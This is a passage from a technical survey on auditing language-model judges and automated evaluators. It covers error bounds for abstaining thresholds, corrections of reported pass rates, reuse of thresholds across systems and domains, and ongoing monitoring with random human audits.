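The headline results use the uncorrected version. Its average error stayed within the limit in every experiment, but an average over splits can't confirm the guarantee that the limit holds in 95% of them. The paper argues, plausibly, that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items, and that valid coverage would be much closer to the uncorrected figures. Still, searching fewer pairs would avoid most of the problem. For a 10% limit, the correction requires at least 160 accepted items without an error when the search covers a million pairs, but only 59 when it covers 25 pairs, made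 from five values for each threshold fixed in advance.

The labels in this study came from a language model that compared each answer with a reference answer, not from a human audit, so the bound limits disagreement with that model's labels. Coverage depended heavily on the choice of labels. For one judge on NQ-Open with a limit of 15%, coverage was 56% with these labels and zero when only an exact match with the reference counted as correct.

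### Limiting false passes alone

The false-pass share can exceed a limit set on risk. At τ = 0.7 in the example audit, the evaluator decides 80 items and passes 60 of them. A risk of 10% would mean 8 wrong verdicts, and if all 8 were passes, the false-pass share would be 13%.

To limit false passes directly, the auditor runs the same sequence of tests on pass verdicts only, counting passes instead of decided items and false passes instead of errors. The bounds from the previous section are 7.7% at τ = 0.7, 8.5% at τ = 0.5 and 10.6% at τ = 0.3. With a limit of 10%, testing now reaches τ = 0.5, one step further than when all errors are counted, because most of the mistakes at that threshold are false fails.

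*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) has the same one-sided design. It bounds the failure rate among the programming tasks that a model accepts and excludes the tasks the model turns down.

Bounding only the error among passes leaves the fails unchecked. At τ = 0.7, one of the 20 fails is wrong, which gives an upper bound of 21.6% on the share of fails that people would pass. An auditor who needs to limit the error among both passes and fails can test each with half of δ, and can set a looser limit for the fails.

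### What an audit of 200 can support

The smallest workable α depends on how many confident verdicts the audit contains. The table gives the minimum number of decided items needed if none is wrong, and the number of errors each method tolerates among the 80 items decided at τ = 0.7.

| Limit α | Items needed: 95% bound | Items needed: SCOPE | Errors allowed in 80: 95% bound | Errors allowed in 80: SCOPE |
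|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| 10% | 29 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 5% | 59 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 2% | 149 | 50 | cannot pass | 0 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | cannot pass | cannot pass |

An evaluator with a true risk of 2.5% at this threshold would meet the 10% limit in 86% of audits with the 95% bound, but would meet the 5% limit in only 13%. For an audit of this size, a 10% limit is realistic, a 5% limit is unlikely to be met, and a 2% limit cannot be met unless nearly all the labels go to confident verdicts.

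Badshah and colleagues also tried tuning on only 200 items, without correcting for the search. With a limit of 20%, one judge's coverage was 96% on TriviaQA and 55% on HotpotQA, compared with 100% and 74% when tuning used 1,000 items. Its coverage with 200 items fell to 38% and 3% with a limit of 10%, and to 2% and 0% with a limit of 5%.

If no threshold qualifies, the evaluator has to abstain on everything. This can happen because the audit is too small or because the evaluator makes too many errors on the items it decides. In the example audit of 200 labels, with a limit of 5%, the observed risk at τ = 0.7 is only 2.5%, so the audit is probably too small. If the same error rate continued, the bound would fall to 5% at about 208 decided items, which would take roughly 520 labels. If the observed risk had been 6%, more labels would probably only have confirmed that the evaluator was not good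 enough, and the remedy would be a better confidence score or a better evaluator.

Loosening α until a threshold passes doesn't solve the problem, because the limit then depends on chance results in the audit. The auditor can still report the bound for the first threshold on the list, since nobody used the labels to choose that threshold. "Below 7.7% with 95% confidence at τ = 0.7" is a valid statement even if the auditor hoped for a limit of 5%.

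### Whether the bounds are too strict

SCOPE criticises exact confidence bounds and fixed-sequence testing for meeting the limit by rejecting a large share of items. The criticism is fair in the example audit, where the stricter guarantee lowers coverage by 20 points. Adding 200 labels, for a total of 400, would avoid this loss if the error rates stayed the same. At τ = 0.3, there would be 16 errors in 240 decided items, the bound would be just under 10%, and both methods would select that threshold.

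Some published comparisons show a larger loss of coverage than is necessary. Lin and Dong's method accepted 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than a method that also gives a high-probability guarantee, but that method used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is loose when errors are rare. For 2 errors in 80 items, Hoeffding's upper bound on the error rate is 16.2%, while the exact bound is 7.7%. Most of the coverage lost in the corrected version of *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* is also avoidable, because it comes from searching a million pairs.

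For a single small audit, the stricter guarantee seems worth the lower coverage. The average guarantee is weakest when there are few labels and one or two items can move the threshold. It also gains its extra coverage by accepting thresholds that the audit can't yet distinguish from bad ones.

### Minimising a cost among certified thresholds

A limit on the error doesn't determine which of the acceptable thresholds to use. Choosing the one with the most coverage is reasonable if wrong verdicts within the limit do little harm, but not if each one does serious harm. A hybrid rule first certifies a set of thresholds and then selects the one with the lowest weighted loss. This gives a statistical basis to Lonkar's advice to apply limits before weights.

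Fixed-sequence testing suits this rule because it guarantees, with 95% confidence, that no certified threshold has a true error rate above α. The auditor can therefore choose among the certified thresholds by any criterion, even one computed from the same labels. SCOPE's guarantee applies only to the loosest threshold that satisfies its condition, so the auditor can't choose among thresholds this way.

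The hallucination judge in the MAPIE documentation follows a rule of this kind with two cut-offs. The software keeps the pairs of cut-offs for which, with 90% confidence, at least 85% of the "not hallucinated" verdicts and 80% of the "hallucinated" ones are right, and the judge abstains on at most 20% of items. The first requirement limits the false-pass share to 15%. Three pairs qualified, and the software selected the one with the fewest abstentions.

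On new data, the judge with these cut-offs abstained on 8% of items, and 87.3% of its "hallucinated" verdicts were right. Choosing cut-offs by observed rates instead gave a judge that never abstained and was right in 80.6% of such verdicts, which also met the target, but narrowly. The extra margin from abstaining was therefore not needed in this run. The judge's scores were random numbers generated to demonstrate the procedure, so the results do not show how well any real judge would perform.

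In the example audit, a 10% limit on the false-pass share certifies τ = 0.7 and τ = 0.5. With the earlier values in minutes, τ = 0.7 takes less total time. If a review took 8 minutes instead of 3, τ = 0.3 would take the least time of the three thresholds, at 928 minutes, but the limit excludes it, so the rule would select τ = 0.5, at 956 minutes. The user would spend an extra 28 minutes per 200 items for the assurance about false passes. These totals are estimated from the same labels, so the expected time for the selected threshold is still somewhat optimistic, even though its error bound is valid.

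## After tuning: correcting reported scores and reusing the thresholds

Tuning can reduce an evaluator's errors, but the evaluator may still pass a very different share of outputs than people would. The judge of merge-conflict repairs, for example, made no false passes on 292 labelled repairs, but it passed only 40% of them, while people passed 62%. False fails lower the pass rate and false passes raise it, so the evaluator's rate matches people's only when the two happen to be equal in number.

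### Correcting the pass rate

Because an audit measures both kinds of error, it can also supply a correction. Let θ be the fraction of outputs that people would pass and p the fraction that the evaluator passes. Let q1 be the fraction of good outputs that it passes and q0 the fraction of bad outputs that it fails. If the evaluator never abstains, its passes are the good outputs it accepts plus the bad ones it lets through:

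p = θ · q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and adds an interval.

Suppose a judge passes 60% of outputs, and the audit estimates are 0.9 for q1 and 0.7 for q0. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%. With these error rates, the raw pass rate is right only when the true rate is 75%. It overstates weaker systems and understates stronger ones, which makes the differences between systems look smaller. An improvement from 50% to 70%, for example, would appear as one from 60% to 72%.

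The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is the discrimination gap, which is the fraction of good outputs the judge passes minus the fraction of bad outputs it passes. Statisticians usually call this Youden's J, which is unrelated to the composite objective J. A judge with a gap of zero passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, so no correction can recover θ from its verdicts.

If the audit sampled passes and fails at different rates, q0 and q1 need sampling weights. Estimates of q0 and q1 should also come from labels that weren't used to choose the threshold, because otherwise both will tend to be too high.

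### The interval and the choice of labels

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in p, q0 and q1. With n automated verdicts, and human labels on m1 good and m0 bad outputs, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² · q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

Collecting more automated verdicts reduces only the first term. To improve the interval in small samples, Lee and colleagues add two imaginary verdicts, one right and one wrong, to each labelled group, make a similar adjustment to p, and shift the centre slightly. In the example, with 100 good and 100 bad outputs labelled, the 95% interval runs from 41% to 59%.

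They simulated a judge with these error rates, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 labels. The corrected interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate.

The number of labels needed varies widely. The paper gives about 200 labels as enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 when a judge with these error rates passes 30% of an unlimited number of outputs. The corrected rate is then exactly zero, so the interval is cut off at zero and only its upper half remains. Even so, the printed formula gives a width of 0.13 for 200 equally divided labels, and a width of 0.1 requires about 360. At a corrected rate of 50%, neither end is cut off, and a width of 0.1 requires about 650 labels.

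Dividing the labels unequally between good and bad outputs can help. The recommended ratio is

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)],

with rough error rates from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. In the example, this gives 107 bad and 93 good outputs. If the judge passed 85% of outputs instead, it would give 47 bad and 153 good. The rule assumes that the judge is nearly always right. An exact version from Choi and colleagues gives 121 and 79 in the first case, although the interval hardly changes. In practice, nobody knows which outputs are good before labelling them, so filling a quota of the rarer kind can take many extra labels.

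### Whether the judge saves any labels

People could instead label a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 outputs and report the fraction they pass. At a true pass rate of 50%, the margin of error would be 6.9 points, compared with about 9 for the corrected judge, which uses 200 labels as well as the 10,000 automated verdicts.

The correction beats a direct audit only if the judge is very accurate. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must be at least 0.854, even when half the outputs are good and the number of automated verdicts is unlimited. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, which is easier. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairs of judge and system on each of two benchmarks. The correction needed fewer human labels than a direct audit for only 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions,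 and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also tests a method called PPI++, which combines both sources. It starts from the human pass rate in the audit and adds

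λ · (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the audited outputs).

The method chooses λ to minimise the variance. In the example, λ would be about 0.63 and the margin of error 5.5 points, better than either source alone. With a poor judge, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. This makes PPI++ the better default when the audit is a random sample of the same system's outputs. The Rogan-Gladen correction is useful mainly when the labels come from a collection with a different share of good outputs, since it requires only that q0 and q1 stay the same.

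### Undecided items

If the evaluator abstains, a correction computed on decided items gives the true pass rate among those items only. The undecided ones may be much better or worse. Without labels for them, the data support only a range, which runs from counting them all as failures to counting them all as passes. If all the SpatialBench-UC checker's verdicts were right, its results after tuning would give these ranges:

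| Generator | Lowest possible pass rate | Highest possible pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12% | 88% |
| BoxDiff | 40% | 98% |
| GLIGEN | 52% | nearly 100% |

Rostane's headline pass rates are the lower ends of the ranges. The ranges overlap, so the verdicts alone don't prove that GLIGEN follows the prompts better than the prompt-only generator, although the many missing objects make this likely.

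Choi and colleagues give bounds of the same form for outputs that nobody has audited, and stress that they are not confidence intervals. Their width reflects missing information rather than sampling error, so labelling more decided items does not narrow them. In a worked example from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), the judge's error rates were unknown for 20% of an agent's runs, which put the success rate between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to the rest gave an estimate of 43.1%, below the lowest possible rate.

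A small random audit of the undecided items quickly narrows the range of possible pass rates. GLIGEN has 384 undecided images. If people labelled 50 of them and passed 20, the undecided images would add about 19 points to the pass rate, for a total of 71% with a margin of about 6 points. Without the audit, the range is 48 points wide.

Another solution is to count "undecided" as "not passed" throughout. The correction formula is still exact if p is the share of all items that the evaluator passes, and q1 and q0 are the shares of all good and all bad items that it passes. The audit must then include undecided items. If the evaluator often abstains on good outputs, the discrimination gap shrinks and the interval widens.

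### Testing a failure rate against a limit

Sometimes we only need to know whether a system fails less often than some limit α. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test this with a small human-labelled set and a large set that only the judge has labelled. They call a flagged failure "positive", so their true positive rate is q0 and their false positive rate is 1 − q1.

If the true failure rate were exactly α, the judge would fail a fraction

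α′ = α · q0 + (1 − α)(1 − q1)

of the outputs. The test certifies the system only if the judge's observed fail rate is below a stricter cut-off. For a 5% chance of certifying a system that is right at the limit, the cut-off is

α′ − 1.645 · √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − α)² · q1(1 − q1)/m1].

The last two terms under the root allow for the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

If the limit is 10% and the judge fails 16 of 20 bad outputs and 9 of 180 good ones in the labelled set, α′ is 12.5%. With 10,000 automated verdicts, the cut-off is 9.6%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 6.2%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a system with a true failure rate of up to about 9.3% could pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate those error rates the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they compared.

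An exact test on 200 human-labelled outputs from the system itself would allow 12 failures, or 6%, so the judge again adds almost nothing for a single system. The paper derives how good the judge must be for its test to be more powerful than direct labelling. It also states a guarantee for finite samples, but the cut-off uses a normal approximation, which is rough with only 20 bad outputs. If the judge had caught all 20, the formula would treat q0 as exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

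### One correction for several systems

It is tempting to measure q0 and q1 once and then correct every system's score with them. This works if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every system's outputs. If the rates for a new system are really q1′ and q0′, the corrected score is off by

[θ(q1′ − q1) + (1 − θ)(q0 − q0′)] / (q0 + q1 − 1),

as Ameur and colleagues show. In the running example, suppose the judge catches only 60% of the new system's bad outputs instead of 70%. The corrected rate would then be 58% instead of 50%. With a discrimination gap of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the same change would cause an error of 25 points.

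Fiedler measured the effect on MMLU-Pro by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| One shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
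| A separate correction for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Gemma outperformed Qwen in biology, but applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge's discrimination gap was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first but overstated its lead threefold.

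Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model and comparing the two before sharing a correction. In biology, this check clearly shows that the gaps differ. In mathematics, the interval for the difference between the gaps includes zero, yet using the shared correction still leads to the conclusion that one of two nearly equal models is better. A reassuring result therefore doesn't prove that sharing is safe. The check also needs labels from every model, which removes much of the labeling that sharing would save.

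This can happen even when the judge isn't told which system it is grading. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that tends to take more steps would therefore get a lower score for the same work. In their own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent never recovered the full ranking in 250 repetitions, even with the exact average error rates.

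### A new system at an old threshold

A threshold is more fragile than the correction, because the false-pass share depends on how many of a system's outputs are good. Suppose that at the chosen τ the evaluator passes 60% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones, and abstains on or fails the rest. The audited system produced 80% good outputs, and a new one produces 20%. The false-pass shares are

- audited system: 0.2 · 0.02 / (0.2 · 0.02 + 0.8 · 0.6) = 0.8%;
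- new system: 0.8 · 0.02 / (0.8 · 0.02 + 0.2 · 0.6) = 11.8%.

The second system therefore exceeds the 5% limit that the first met comfortably, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Reusing the threshold is usually safe for a stronger system, but a weaker one needs a stricter threshold or a new audit.

The error rates can also change with the subject matter. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) studied judges that check whether a database query answers a user's question. The production judge, gpt-4o-mini, often rejected correct queries because the results contained codes such as "E" and "z", which it treated as invalid grades although both were valid in that database.

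When Liu and colleagues moved three stronger judges from this telecom database to a financial one, the rate of wrongly flagged queries rose from 4.7% to 17.0% for gpt-5.4-mini, from 3.7% to 7.5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 1.6% to 7.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison is imperfect because the telecom sample deliberately included many queries that the old judge had flagged. The sampling choice strongly affected the old judge's measured agreement with human labels, with a kappa of 0.04 on that sample but 0.42 on 200 queries drawn at random.

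### Moving confidence scores between domains

A confidence score of 0.8 could mean something different in a new domain, even if the error rates looked similar. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a rule for converting scores into probabilities carries over. They used 13 judges and outputs from two small models, across eight domains including mathematics, code, summaries and factual questions. In each of 1,176 transfers, they fitted the rule in one domain and applied it in another. They labelled answers automatically, using methods such as unit tests and answer matching, so the study contains no human judgments.

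The harm rate is the fraction of transfers in which the converted scores were less accurate than the raw ones. These are the results for the main set of 448 transfers:

| Method | Labels used for fitting | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling (two fitted constants) | 24 from the old domain | 34% |
| Temperature scaling (one fitted constant) | 24 from the old domain | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | 12% |
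| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | 9% |

A few labels from the new domain worked better than more labels from the old one, and this was also true for the second model's outputs. But the intervals are wide because each domain had only 40 items, and the interval for the 9% figure runs from 0% to 24%.

The difference in accuracy between two domains did not reliably predict whether a transfer was safe. Its correlation with the change in error was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 for the second model. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test to reject bad transfers, but it rejected nothing with 16 labels and detected only 13% of the harmful transfers with 1,024.

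They also found that, with the threshold held at 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728. A team that rescales its scores must therefore convert its threshold too, or choose a new one. Sixteen labels are enough to improve the scores, but not to show that false passes stay below 5%, which requires at least 59 confident passes without an error.

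### Changes in context and evidence

A judge can become more lenient without any change to the model, the instructions or the items. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three language models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some runs, the conversation already contained a different solution that the model had checked and repaired. In the control runs, it contained an unrelated exchange of similar length.

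After the earlier check and repair, the rate at which the models wrongly reported errors in correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found no detectable improvement in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from faulty ones; the models had become less likely to report errors overall.

Overall accuracy rose slightly because the models had been too strict, but false passes also rose. One model missed 3.1% of faulty solutions without the earlier exchange and 4.3% with it. Other models may not shift this way, since one of two models that the researchers had screened out for not responding to changes in framing became stricter instead. The safest practice is to judge each item in a fresh conversation, set up exactly as it was during the audit.

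Badshah and colleagues report a more reassuring result for their two-threshold judge, which searches the web when it is unsure. They repeated the searches about three months later for the same 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. Many of the pages had changed. The overlap between the old and new top three results averaged 0.47 on one dataset and 0.40 on the other, where 1 would mean identical sets. When they applied the old thresholds to the new evidence, the error rate stayed below the limit for each of the five limits on both datasets, and coverage changed by at most 6 points.

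Only the search results changed in this test; the questions, answers and judge stayed the same, and the labels came from another language model. The test shows that the thresholds can still work when web pages change, but not that they would still work after three months of new users, new systems and updates to the judge.

### When to audit again

Liu and colleagues re-audit their judges whenever the database structure or a judge's version changes, rather than at fixed intervals. This makes sense because most known causes of failure are specific events. The table lists suggested responses to each one.

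| Change | What the old labels still provide | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| New judge, judge version or prompt | The human labels themselves; rerun the judge on the same items | A fresh set for the final bound |
| New system, same tasks | A first estimate of q0 and q1 | Confident passes from the new system, plus some fails and undecided items |
| New domain or database | Very little | A full audit |
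| New search results or other evidence | The labels, if the right answers have not changed | A small random check |

Replacing the judge takes the least work, since human labels don't depend on who else graded the item. But if a team compares many judges or prompts on the same labels, the winner will look better than it is, as with any threshold search. A judge can also change without notice while its name stays the same. Liu and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google did not give dated version names for the models the study used. Rerunning the judge regularly on a fixed set of labelled items would reveal such a change without new human labels.

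### Monitoring with random audits

Rerunning old items can't detect a change in the outputs being evaluated, so people have to keep labelling a random sample of new ones. Ameur and colleagues recommend random human audits as the default when there is a budget for them, because an audit's validity depends on a sampling plan that the evaluator's owner controls rather than on assumptions about the judge.

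In their method, each output has a known probability φ of going to a person. A model first predicts the chance m that a person would pass the output. An unaudited output contributes m to the estimated pass rate, and an audited one contributes

m + (Y − m)/φ,

where Y is 1 if the person passes it and 0 otherwise. With φ = 10% and m = 0.9, an output that the person fails contributes −8.1, which makes up for similar failures among the outputs nobody checked. The average is right even if the predictions are poor, although good predictions make it more precise. In the four-agent benchmark where the shared correction failed, this kept every agent's bias below 0.3 percentage points.

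Repeating a check makes a false alert more likely. Suppose people label 20 random confident passes every week, and two or more false passes trigger an alert. If the false-pass share rises from 1% to 10%, the alert has a 61% chance of going off in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. But if the share stays at 1%, the chance of at least one false alert in a year is 59%.

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. In 200 simulated streams of 3,000 outputs, Ameur and colleagues recalculated a 95% interval after every output. The intervals contained the true rate at every step in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals designed to contain the true rate at every step, did so in 99.5%.

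The sequence works like a bet against each possible pass rate. Each bet starts with a capital of 1, which grows when the audited results differ from those expected at that rate. If the rate is the true one, the bet is fair, so the chance that its capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains all the rates whose capital is still below 20. An auditor can check the results as often as they like, stop at any time and adjust which outputs people label next, but the intervals are wider than ordinary ones.

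This guarantee holds only if the system does not change and tasks arrive independently. After an update, the auditor has to start a new sequence because the earlier labels describe the old version.
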